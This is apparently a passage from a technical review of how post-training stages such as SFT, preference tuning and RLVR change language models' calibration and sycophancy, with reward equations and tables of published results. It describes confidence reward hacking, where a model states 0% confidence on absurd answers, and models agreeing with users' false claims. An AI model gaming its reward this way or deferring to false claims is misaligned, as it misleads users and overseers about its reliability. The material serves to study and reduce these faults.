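In RLVR, the training signal is the right-or-wrong grade. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, point out that the usual reward of 1 or 0 is the same for a lucky guess as for a well-founded answer, and the same for an abstention as for an error. If a model is 60% sure of "Rome", its expected reward is 0.6 whether it adds "I'm 60% sure" or "I'm certain". *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) also describes this reward as independent of the model's confidence. Verbalized confidence can therefore rise or fall during RLVR as a side effect of other changes.

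The reward does affect token probabilities. Suppose a model's first choice is right 60% of the time and its second choice 40%. A model that samples them in those proportions is calibrated and gets an average reward of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. A model that always gives its first choice gets 0.6. Reward maximization therefore pushes the probability of the first choice towards 1, while its accuracy stays at 60%. Log loss would penalize that shift heavily. A penalty for moving away from the starting model limits the shift, but some developers leave this penalty out.

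The fault lies in this particular reward, and reinforcement learning can use a better one. Damani and colleagues have the model state a confidence *q* with its answer, and subtract a Brier term from the reward:

$$R = a - (q - a)^2$$

where *a* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For an answer with a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is highest at *q* = *p*, where it equals *p*². With *p* = 0.6, an honest "60%" earns 0.36 and an inflated "90%" earns 0.27. Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

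Not every proper scoring rule works here. If log loss replaces the Brier term, an honest answer at 60% confidence has an expected reward of −0.07, while a deliberately absurd answer stated at 0% confidence gets 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) calls this confidence reward hacking and shows that it can arise on practical datasets. It also describes a range of rewards that favour either overconfidence or underconfidence, and finds that models tend to pick up the corresponding bias.

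Rewarding answers that pass a correct checking program should reduce sycophancy where such a program applies, because agreeing with a user's wrong answer earns nothing. This works only if the training prompts include users' mistaken claims. The program also gives a right answer the same score whether or not it opens with flattery such as "What a sharp question."

### Preference tuning as a tilt

Shapira and colleagues, in their analysis of RLHF, start from the usual training goal: a high reward, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The starting model is whatever preference tuning begins from, normally an SFT model. If training reached this goal perfectly, the probability of response *y* to prompt *x* would be

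$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z_x(\beta)}$$

Here *r* is the reward and *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The tilt strength *β* is larger when the penalty for moving away from the starting model is weaker. Training in effect multiplies the probability of each response by a weight that grows exponentially with its reward. DPO derives its loss from the same formula.

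Suppose the starting model agrees with a user's false claim in 20% of its responses, the reward is 1 for agreeing and 0 for correcting the user, and *β* is 1. Agreement gets a weight of 0.2 × 2.72 = 0.54 and correction a weight of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the tuned model agrees in 0.54/1.34, or about 40%, of its responses. If the starting model agreed in 2% of its responses, the same reward would raise the rate to about 5%.

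The general result is a theorem about covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Let *g* be 1 for a response that agrees with the false claim and 0 for any other. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{start}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{start}}}\!\left(g,\, e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z_x(\beta)}$$

The left side is the change in the rate of agreement. It is positive when, among the responses the starting model would produce, those that agree tend to have larger weights. In the example, the covariance is 0.275 and *Z* is 1.344, which gives the rise of 20 points.

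For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the right side becomes

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z_x(\beta)}$$

where *p* is the starting rate of agreement, and *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>0</sub> are the average weights of agreeing and correcting responses. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) explains why the model that started at 2% rose by only 3 points. If the starting model almost never agrees with a false claim, there is almost nothing for tuning to amplify. This is an interaction between layers: the same preference data and reward can add 20 points of agreement to one model and 3 to another, because of differences in their earlier training. In log-odds, though, both models move by the same amount.

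The theorem holds for any behaviour that can be scored, so *g* could also stand for an assertive tone. In experiments, some reward models have given confident wording higher scores. Preference tuning with such a model should make responses sound more certain by the same mechanism.

When the tilt is weak, whether agreement rises or falls depends only on average rewards. It rises if agreeing responses have a higher mean reward than corrections, a difference that Shapira and colleagues call the mean reward gap. Under a strong tilt, a few extreme scores can reverse the result. For example, if every agreeing response scores 1, while nine out of ten corrections score 0 and the tenth scores 5, the mean is 1 for agreement and 0.5 for correction. If 20% of responses agree before the tilt, a tilt strength of 0.1 raises agreement to 20.6%, but a strength of 1 lowers it to about 4%. A few agreeing responses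 with very high scores would have the opposite effect.

### How comparisons create the reward gap

When raters compare two agreeing responses, or two corrections, their choice cannot show whether they prefer agreement. Only a mixed pair can, with one response of each kind. Shapira and colleagues therefore define the bias in the comparisons as the average log-odds that the agreeing response wins a mixed pair:

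$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(y_{\text{agree}} \succ y_{\text{correct}})}{P(y_{\text{correct}} \succ y_{\text{agree}})}\right]$$

If raters follow the Bradley–Terry formula and there are unlimited comparisons, the mean reward gap equals *B*. The reward gap of 1 in the earlier example would arise if raters chose the agreeing response in 73% of mixed pairs of every kind. If they chose it in 60%, the gap would be 0.41 and agreement would rise from 20% to 27%. A fairly mild preference among raters can produce a visible change in the model.

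Agreeing responses can win most comparisons with corrections and still have a lower average reward. Suppose that nine out of ten agreeing responses beat corrections 70% of the time, and the tenth wins only once in 10,000 comparisons. Agreement wins 63% of the comparisons overall, but *B* is −0.16, because the Bradley–Terry formula gives a response that almost always loses a very low score, which pulls down the average. If raters' choices do not fit the formula at all, the sign of *B* is reliable only when the bias is large compared with the reward model's error on mixed pairs.

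In some studies, human raters prefer responses that agree with the user, and Shapira and colleagues consider two reasons. A rater may like a response that sounds supportive, or may share the user's misconception and think the agreeing response is correct. The second reason should apply most strongly when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, so Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such ratings produce more sycophantic models than ratings by independent people. They did not test this. Clicks on a chatbot's thumbs-up button are ratings of this kind, since they come from the person who wrote the prompt.

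### Best-of-*N* selection and a penalty for agreement

Best-of-*N* selection, here among *N* responses from the starting model, can amplify agreement without changing the network. Write *U* for a response's reward quantile, the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher. The change in the rate of agreement is then

$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{start}}}\!\left(g,\, U^{N-1}\right)$$

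As *N* grows, *U*<sup>N−1</sup> becomes tiny for all but the highest-scoring responses, so the result depends increasingly on what those responses are like. In the extreme case where every agreeing response outscores every correction, the user sees a correction only if all *N* draws are corrections. A model that agrees in 20% of single responses would agree in 59% of cases with *N* = 4 and 97% with *N* = 16. The sampling layer produces this increase, but the preference data used to train the reward model determine whether sampling raises or lowers agreement.

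The theory also gives a remedy. Shapira and colleagues look for the model that is closest to the ordinary RLHF result but agrees with false claims no more often than the starting model did. Training produces it if the reward for agreeing with a false claim is reduced by

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the first example *λ* is 1, which cancels the reward gap but leaves agreement at 20%, because the penalty does not remove the agreement produced by earlier training. In practice the penalty would also need a detector for agreement with false claims, including agreement expressed through framing or omission. A model under training may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues derive the correction but do not train a model with it.

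### Tests with open reward models

One test of how often rewards favour agreement used factual questions with a user's mistaken suggestion, or an objection to the model's first answer, added to them. For each prompt, the model generated 64 agreeing responses under an instruction to support the user and 64 correcting ones under an instruction to put accuracy first. Three open reward models, of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, scored the responses. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average reward. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher for prompts in which the user objected.

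The rewards favoured correction on most prompts. The overall effect of tuning depends on how large the reward gaps are in each direction and how often the starting model agrees in each case, and a count of prompts doesn't measure either of these.

The measured gaps may also partly reflect style, because the two instructions produced responses that differed in tone as well as agreement, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment. A reward model that merely gave higher scores to encouraging language would have looked sycophantic in this test. Some prompts also had no real error to correct, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

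In a second experiment, the researchers tested the predicted direction by dividing the prompts by the sign of the reward gap and applying best-of-*N* selection to a separate Llama 3 model that had been through SFT. As *N* grew, the selected response agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less often on the others. The reward gap therefore predicted the behaviour of a model that had not written the responses used to measure it.

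They also compared this SFT model with a public version further trained with reinforcement learning, which was more sycophantic across the full set of prompts. This result agrees with the theory but is weaker evidence for it, because the comparison covers the whole reinforcement learning stage and does not isolate the reward gap.

The equations assume unlimited comparisons and training that reaches its goal perfectly. Under those assumptions, tuning only reweights responses that the starting model could already give, so it amplifies existing agreement but cannot create it. Real training adjusts one network for all prompts at once, so a habit rewarded on one kind of question can spread to others. The theory does not establish how much agreement real pipelines add. Calculating this for a particular chatbot would require the starting model's rate of agreement, the rewards of its responses and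 the effective strength of the tilt, and outsiders can rarely measure any of these for a commercial product.

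## Calibration measured before and after post-training

If the argument about log loss is right, a base model's token probabilities should match its accuracy fairly closely, and they may stop doing so once developers train the model on preferences or rewards. Since 2022, researchers have tested this by giving the base and post-trained versions of a model the same questions, and most have found that post-training makes calibration worse. They agree much less about which part of post-training is responsible.

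### From Anthropic's base models to the GPT-4 plots

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested four of Anthropic's base models, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Each prompt labelled the possible answers with letters, and the researchers took the probability the model gave each letter as its confidence in that answer. In this format the larger models were well calibrated on a wide range of subjects, even on questions that play on common misconceptions.

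Calibration depended on the question format. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", the 52-billion-parameter model chose it too rarely, and both accuracy and calibration fell. When they asked a model, without worked examples, whether an answer it had generated was true, it typically gave a probability near 50%, and calibration was poor. The good calibration of base models was therefore a finding about questions in a favourable format. The researchers also ran a quick test on RLHF versions of the models, which looked badly miscalibrated until the temperature was raised to 2.5.

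The following year, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) included reliability diagrams for the base and post-trained models on part of MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The base model's curve lies almost exactly on the diagonal, with an ECE of 0.007, while the post-trained model has an ECE of 0.074. Later papers routinely cite these plots as evidence that RLHF damages calibration.

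A loss of accuracy probably doesn't explain the change, because the two versions of GPT-4 did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exams that OpenAI tried. But a single pair of plots cannot show which part of post-training was responsible. OpenAI used example responses, a reward model and extra rewards from classifiers that checked whether the model refused the right requests, and it withheld the details. It attributed the drop to the post-training process as a whole, which is a safer claim than the one about RLHF. The plots also don't show whether a chat template contributed. Outsiders could not rerun the test because OpenAI never released the base model to the public.

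The size of the error is also easy to misread, because the plots pool the confidence in all four options of each question. Suppose a model gives its first choice 97% and each of the others 1%, and its first choice is right 70% of the time. On the first choice alone, confidence exceeds accuracy by 27 points. Over all four options the ECE is 0.135, or 13.5 points, because each rejected option is right 10% of the time, a gap of 9 points. A user sees only the first choice, so GPT-4's ECE of 0.074 may understate the overconfidence that matters in use.

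### Six open models, with and without a chat template

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used MMLU questions to measure the separate effects of post-training and the chat template in six open models. The table gives the ECE of each model's answer-letter probabilities. The last column, calculated from the other three, is the share of the total rise in ECE that came with the template.

| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain text | Post-trained, chat template | Template's share |
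|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 57% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 1% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 24% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 16% |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 | 17% |

Post-training raised calibration error in all six models, and the template raised it further in each. Accuracy also rose, by 3.7 points with post-training and another 1.1 with the template, but confidence rose more.

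The averages in the last row describe none of the models well. Post-training and the template contribute almost equally in Llama 3.1 8B, and the template adds slightly more than post-training in the 70-billion-parameter version. In Gemma 3 4B, post-training adds 32 points and the template adds 4. Without Gemma 3 4B, the mean rise from post-training falls from 13.1 points to 9.3.

Gemma's small template effect may also reflect a ceiling. A model that is right 58% of the time can be overconfident by at most 42 points on the answers it chooses, and Gemma 3 4B reached that limit with its template. It was already close to the limit without the template, so the error had little room to grow. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe scoring all four options, but a 42-point error is plausible only for the chosen answer. Llama 3.1 8B started much further from its ceiling. The template's share of the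 overconfidence therefore depends partly on how overconfident training had already made the model.

The base models were not tested in the template, so these figures cannot show whether the markup raises confidence by itself or only through what post-training taught the model about it. A small part of the difference could also come from wording, because the templated prompt opens with an instruction to answer the question, while the plain prompt introduces "a multiple-choice question (with answer)".

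### Confidence in an answer under the assistant's label

To find out how a template might inflate confidence, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each chat model a question with an answer already filled in and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They varied only whether the answer appeared in the assistant's turn, as though the model had given it, or in the user's message.

The models were more confident in the same answer when it was labeled as the assistant's, which Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call an ownership bias. The average difference was 15.8 percentage points when the researchers measured P(True), 18.1 when they asked for a percentage, and 26.8 when they asked for a phrase from "very low" to "very high". Expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 9.8, 17.9 and 26.1 points, respectively.

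The models gave a confidence figure for each of the four options in turn, and these should total 100% because only one answer is right. The total was between about 135% and 243%, depending on the measure, for answers in the user's message, and between 198% and 315% for answers in the assistant's turn. The models were overconfident in both positions, and labelling the answer as the assistant's made it worse.

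The size of the effect varied a great deal between models. When asked for a percentage, Llama 3.1 70B gave figures only 1.5 points higher for the assistant's answers, while Qwen3 30B gave figures 35 points higher. On average, the effect went in the same direction for maths problems, questions about misconceptions and MMLU questions without listed options. It also held for GPT-5.2, a closed OpenAI model, whose ECE was 7.7 to 11.3 points higher when the answer appeared as its own.

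"Ownership" here refers to how the prompt labels an answer. Three of the four planted answers to each MMLU question were wrong, and the model had usually not chosen them. The two prompts also differ in small ways besides the label, such as asking about "your answer" in one and "the answer" in the other. The gaps are still large for such small changes, and they show that a deployed chatbot's confidence depends on how software formats the conversation. Putting the answer in the user's message before asking for a confidence figure brought some models back to about the calibration of their base versions, with no retraining.

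Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues contrast this result with sycophancy, arguing that if deference determined the models' confidence, the models would have reported higher confidence in answers from the user. The argument is sound for this test, where the user only presents an answer on a quiz sheet. The experiment did not include the pressure from a user who says "I'm pretty sure it's New York."

### Post-training one stage at a time

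A comparison of base and chat models treats post-training as a single step. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined its stages separately, using the published checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B after SFT, after DPO and after RLVR. It tested each checkpoint on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that call for short written answers, and measured confidence in three ways: the average probability of the answer's tokens, the confidence the model stated when asked, and semantic entropy, which is calculated by sampling several answers, grouping them by meaning and measuring how widely they are spread.

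| ECE on TriviaQA | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.163 | 0.196 | 0.212 |
| Stated confidence | 0.300 | 0.227 | 0.205 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.258 | 0.197 | 0.191 |

Calibration got worse with each stage when measured by token probability, but improved with each stage by the other two measures. Whether preference tuning appears to damage or improve calibration therefore depends on the measure used. Tan and colleagues attribute the uneven results for stated confidence to how heavily it relies on the model's ability to follow instructions. On that reading, the later stages made OLMo better at answering questions about its confidence.

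All three post-trained checkpoints were more miscalibrated than the base model in the token-probability plots, so calibration had already worsened after SFT. Tan and colleagues also had the base model compute the probability of each token in the final model's answers, and the ECE fell from 0.212 to 0.027. The answers were the same, so accuracy was unchanged and the whole difference came from the probabilities. If OLMo's ECE was roughly 0.027 before post-training, SFT added about 14 points of error, and DPO and RLVR together added about 5. This is only an estimate, since a model's confidence in another model's answers may differ from its confidence in its own.

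Supervised fine-tuning uses log loss, which ought to favour calibration, but developers choose the example responses because they are good answers. A model trained on them may learn that the assistant's answers are nearly always right. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite Zhu and colleagues (2023), who identified instruction tuning and synthetic training data as the main causes of miscalibration. That finding would fit this explanation.

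In the Mistral lineage that Nakkiran and colleagues tested, calibration based on agreement among sampled answers got worse between SFT and DPO, while a similar measure improved in OLMo 2. The two lineages differ in their data and recipes, so these results don't yet show that DPO harms calibration in general.

The gap between base and post-trained probabilities persists in larger models. On TriviaQA, the chat versions of Qwen2.5 had an ECE of 0.341 at 7 billion parameters and 0.209 at 72 billion. Using the base models' probabilities for the same answers lowered these to 0.112 and 0.044. But base probabilities can also be unreliable. On Natural Questions, a set built from people's web searches, they lowered OLMo 2's ECE only from 0.440 to 0.230. Much of the overconfidence on those questions would remain even if post-training had not changed the probabilities.

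Tan and colleagues also found that linearly mapping the chat model's internal state to the base model's recovered most of the benefit, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.031 for OLMo 2 on TriviaQA. Post-training seems to have changed how the model turns its internal state into probabilities without erasing the information needed for good calibration.

### Reinforcement learning on checked answers

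The last column of the OLMo table shows a small effect of RLVR. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) tracked RLVR's effect during training. They trained Qwen3-8B, with its extended reasoning mode switched off, on maths problems using GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm. GRPO samples a group of answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The researchers then tested the model on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, with eight samples per problem.

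They avoided relying on ECE alone, because a model that becomes more accurate can close part of the gap without becoming any more careful. Their extra measure, positive calibration error, counts only the bins in which confidence is too high:

$$\mathrm{PCE} = \sum_{m:\ \mathrm{conf}(B_m) > \mathrm{acc}(B_m)} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl(\mathrm{conf}(B_m) - \mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr)$$

During training, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so it ended up almost equally sure of everything. Positive calibration error rose from 0.312 to 0.362 even though accuracy improved.

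These figures fit the prediction that a right-or-wrong reward pushes the probability of the favoured answer towards 1. However, Qwen3-8B had already been through its developer's full post-training, and its error was 0.312 before Ma and colleagues began, so the additional RLVR accounts for only about 0.05 of the final 0.36. The experiment doesn't show how much earlier reinforcement learning contributed to the rest. The test set also has only 30 problems, and they are very hard, which leaves a lot of room for overconfidence.

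Ma and colleagues offer a proof that training for accuracy conflicts with training for calibration. If a model is overconfident, and is more confident in right answers than in wrong ones, then a step towards higher accuracy is partly a step away from good calibration. But they hold accuracy fixed when they calculate the calibration step, so they leave out how higher accuracy itself narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. The measured rise in positive calibration error is better evidence of a conflict than the proof.

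The conflict is avoidable in practice, and reinforcement learning can make stated confidence better calibrated if developers reward calibration. The researchers had the model state a confidence figure after its reasoning and rewarded the two separately. They based the figure's reward partly on how many of the answers sampled for the same question were right, which is a steadier signal than a single success or failure. Averaged over five maths benchmarks, ECE fell from 0.435 in the starting model to 0.128, and accuracy matched that of ordinary GRPO.

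### Supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning

If reinforcement learning is the source of the problem, a final round of SFT might undo some of it. Xie, Liu and Yao tested this in *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) using Qwen3-4B, whose original training ended with reinforcement learning. They trained three copies on the same data, one with SFT, one with GRPO and one with DPO. The training data and tests came from the same seven tasks, four with fixed options and three with open answers. For the open answers, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

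| Average over seven tasks | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

SFT cut the error by almost four-fifths and also made the model's confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. In another experiment, the model looked up extra text for a trivia question whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. Before SFT, moving the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 raised the share of questions with a lookup only from 25.0% to 30.6%. So the model's confidence was between those values for fewer than 6% of the questions, and it was more than 90% sure of about 69% of its answers, although only 54% were right. After SFT, the same change of threshold raised the share from 1.6% to 83.5%.

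In Xie and colleagues' measurements, ECE fell after both GRPO and DPO, while AUROC barely moved after GRPO and dropped by about two points after DPO. They still conclude that both methods degrade confidence, and they attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, which would narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy even if confidence stayed the same. That doesn't explain the results on TriviaQA without supporting text, where accuracy stayed within a point of its starting value but ECE fell from 0.255 to 0.191 with GRPO and to 0.172 with DPO. The training data included questions about whether the model's own answers were correct, so both methods may have taught the model something about judging its answers.

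The same feature limits the SFT result, because the researchers tested the model on the seven tasks it had trained on, including the self-assessment questions. The result shows that SFT after reinforcement learning can restore calibration on familiar kinds of question. It is weaker evidence that ordinary SFT on a general mix of conversations would restore calibration, and the OLMo 2 results suggest that such training might worsen it.

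*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) found that fine-tuning on domain-specific knowledge after RLHF or DPO greatly reduced overconfidence in wrong answers and slightly increased confidence in right ones. The paper also derives a critical accuracy level that separates models that can be well calibrated without losing performance from those that cannot. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) proposes reducing overconfidence earlier, by correcting the reward during RLHF.

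### Other ways of measuring confidence

Most of the evidence that post-training harms calibration comes from token probabilities, which chatbot users rarely see. Tests of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude in 2023 suggested that post-training might not do the same harm to the confidence these models state. On three sets of factual questions, their stated confidence was typically better calibrated than their token probabilities, often with about half the expected calibration error (ECE).

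Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore repeated their comparison with three further measures, asking about each of the four options in turn. These are the averages over the six models:

| Average ECE on MMLU | Base | Post-trained, plain text | Post-trained, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter probability | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |
| P(True) | 0.096 | 0.272 | 0.288 |
| Stated percentage | 0.393 | 0.548 | 0.608 |
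| Stated phrase | 0.340 | 0.453 | 0.501 |

When the prompt was plain text, post-training made calibration worse for every model on every measure. This is the best evidence that the finding does not depend on how confidence is measured. The template's effect is less consistent. It lowered the P(True) error in three of the six models, and in Llama 3.1 8B it cut the error of the stated percentages from 0.649 to 0.513.

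Stated confidence has more room for error than letter probability, so this table doesn't show that it is worse. Letter probabilities share a fixed total, so a model that puts nearly all of it on one option must give the others almost none. But a model can state "100%" for each of the four options in turn, which would produce an ECE of 0.75. The base models' high ECE on the stated-confidence measures may also reflect confusion about the task, since those models haven't been trained to rate their own confidence.

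When Tan and colleagues scored only the answers that chat models actually gave, stated confidence did better, as it had in 2023, with a lower ECE than average token probability in 13 of 15 comparisons across three models and five sets of questions. Its ECE was still high, from 0.15 to 0.48. A user who asks one of these chatbots how sure it is will probably get a more useful figure than the raw probabilities, but usually still an unreliable one.

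Post-training can also weaken the link between confidence and correctness, which is a more serious fault than raising every confidence by the same amount. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They sampled 12 answers to each question and measured uncertainty by how much the answers varied in meaning. AUROC, which here measures how well uncertainty separates wrong answers from right ones, fell from 87.5% in the base model to 79.2% in the chat model on TriviaQA, and from 77.8% to 68.1% on Natural Questions.

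Part of the loss came from sensitivity to wording. When Cox and colleagues spread the 12 samples over six paraphrases of each question, the base model's AUROC hardly changed, but the chat model's rose to 83.6% on TriviaQA and 73.1% on Natural Questions, closing about half the gap between the models on both datasets. The chat model's answers to any one phrasing varied too little to show its uncertainty, and using different phrasings revealed some of it.

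None of these measures covers the tone of ordinary replies, which can become more cautious after post-training. In the report that contains the calibration plots, OpenAI also warned that RLHF could leave a model "excessively hedging" on harmless requests. GPT-4's post-training may therefore have made the model's probabilities for multiple-choice answer letters more extreme while making some of its prose more cautious.

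## Sycophancy measured at each stage of training

Many papers attribute sycophancy to preference tuning because raters often favour responses that agree with them. Researchers can test this by comparing checkpoints, as they do for calibration. The first tests, in 2022 and 2023, gave conflicting results on whether base models are sycophantic.

### The early dispute over base models

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2022) tested models with prompts in which a user gives a short biography, states a view and asks a question with two possible answers. One user is a language researcher who values work on interpreting models and asks whether most of that work is on the wrong track. The questions cover philosophy, language research and politics, and most have no agreed answer. A model that ignored the user's view would match it about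 half the time. Anthropic's larger models, of up to 52 billion parameters, matched it far more often. They did so about as much before any RLHF as after many steps of it, so RLHF could not have created the tendency.

Later papers summarise this result differently. Wei, Huang and colleagues write in one part of *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2023) that RLHF increased sycophancy in these models, and in another that RLHF "does not reduce (and sometimes increases)" sycophancy. Yao and colleagues write that RLHF neither increased the behaviour nor removed it.

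Wei and colleagues put the same kinds of question to Google's PaLM base models, with 8 to 540 billion parameters, and to Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned versions. Agreement with the user rose by 19.8% between the 8-billion and 62-billion-parameter base models, and by another 10.0% at 540 billion. Instruction tuning raised it at every size, and by 26.0% in the smallest model. This tuning was SFT, with no preference comparisons, so agreement can increase without preference tuning. One suggested reason is that instruction data do not teach a model to distinguish a user's opinions from their instructions. Larger models may also be better at working out which option fits the user's biography, so a small base model may score low more because it can't identify that option than because it is less inclined to agree.

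A second test used 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. When the user stated no opinion, all but the smallest Flan-PaLM model rejected the sums almost every time. When a user who claimed to be a mathematics professor endorsed the sum, all the models tended to agree. Wei and colleagues then gave the models another 1,000 steps of SFT on examples in which the truth of a claim did not depend on the user's opinion of it. Agreement with the user on the opinion questions fell by between 4.7% and 10.0%, and the larger models rejected the false sums whatever the user thought, but the smallest model began to accept all of them. SFT can therefore raise or lower sycophancy, depending on the examples and the model.

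Also in 2023, a blogger known as nostalgebraist tested OpenAI's base models on the language-research questions. According to Yao and colleagues, these models showed little or no sycophancy, and only the later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with users. Base models from different companies seemed to behave differently, and outsiders could not find out why because the companies had not published their training data or intermediate checkpoints.

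### Scores along three open pipelines

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. The developers of these models published their checkpoints and all their data except the pretraining data for Tülu 3, which starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

The researchers ran three benchmarks at each stage. One of them, SycEval, tests factual answers, here to 500 maths and 500 medical questions. Whenever a checkpoint answered correctly, another model invented a wrong answer and the material for eight objections supporting it. The objections ranged from a plain statement, through a claim of expertise and an argument, to a made-up journal article. Half of them followed the checkpoint's answer in the same conversation, and the other half came before the question in a fresh prompt. The score is the share of these trials in which a right answer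 became a wrong one, so it combines giving in to an objection after answering with deferring to one made beforehand.

The opinion benchmark reuses the questions from Perez and colleagues, with 50% as the neutral score. The researchers measured social sycophancy with ELEPHANT, Cheng and colleagues' benchmark. Its score here averages four rates: how often a model validates people who ask for advice, how often it avoids giving them direct guidance, how often it validates posters whom a Reddit community had judged to be wrong, and how often it accepts a doubtful premise.

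| Sycophancy (%) | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual (SycEval) | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Social (ELEPHANT) | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
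| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In all nine rows, the SFT checkpoint already had at least 92% of the preference-tuned checkpoint's score. Preference tuning raised the score in four rows, by an average of 4.2 points, and lowered it in another four. SFT had a much larger effect, raising social sycophancy by an average of 31 points over the base models and agreement with opinions by 14, and lowering the factual score by 13. Yang and colleagues also put more weight on SFT data than on preference data, based on an analysis of the models' internal activations.

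The 92% figure understates the importance of the later stages because it includes the model's score before SFT and, on the opinion questions, the 50% that a neutral model would score. Measured from 50%, Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint had 83% of the preference-tuned checkpoint's lean towards the user, while OLMo 3's SFT checkpoint had only 68% of the final model's. OLMo 3's opinion score rose most, by 11.7 points, in the RLVR stage that followed preference tuning. Comparing checkpoints cannot show whether the rewards, the prompts or simply more training caused that rise.

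The measured effect of SFT also depends on which checkpoint it is compared with. SmolLM3 had a mid-training checkpoint between the base model and SFT, with a factual score of 24.5%. SFT lowered the score by 12.5 points compared with the base model but more than doubled it compared with the mid-training checkpoint. On advice questions, the share of responses that validated the user fell from 22% in the base model to 16% after mid-training, then rose to 80% after SFT.

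The comparison between SFT and preference tuning is more reliable than any comparison with the base models, because both tuned checkpoints used the same chat template. The base models of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 have no template, so they received plain text. In the conversational half of SycEval, that text ended with "Revised Answer:", which is a cue to change the answer. Some of the apparent improvement from base to SFT may come from removing that cue. Base models also gave many malformed replies to ELEPHANT's questions, and their scores in the table cover only the coherent ones.

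These models are also fairly small and were tuned on particular sets of preference data. The results show that preference tuning can add little sycophancy, but it may have added more in a commercial chatbot whose developer rewarded users' approval.

### How far a claim moves a model, and how firmly the model held its answer

How often a model changes its answers depends on both how strongly the user's claim influences it and how strongly it favored its original answers, so Yao and colleagues measured the two separately. They gave each model multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and recorded the probability it assigned to each option letter.

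Let *a* be the model's own answer, *x* the option that the user names, and *p*<sub>0</sub> the probabilities without the user's sentence. The gap is the lead of *a* over *x*, and the push is how much of that lead the sentence takes away:

$$\text{gap}_0 = \log p_0(a) - \log p_0(x), \qquad \text{push} = \text{gap}_0 - \text{gap}_s$$

Here gap<sub>s</sub> is the lead once the sentence is in the prompt. A flip happens when *x* becomes the model's answer, which requires a push at least as large as the original gap. In this invented example, a user says "I think it's New York" to two models that both prefer Rome:

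| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Gap without the remark | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Probability of Rome | 73% | 98% |
| Push from the remark | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Gap with the remark | −0.5 | 2.0 |
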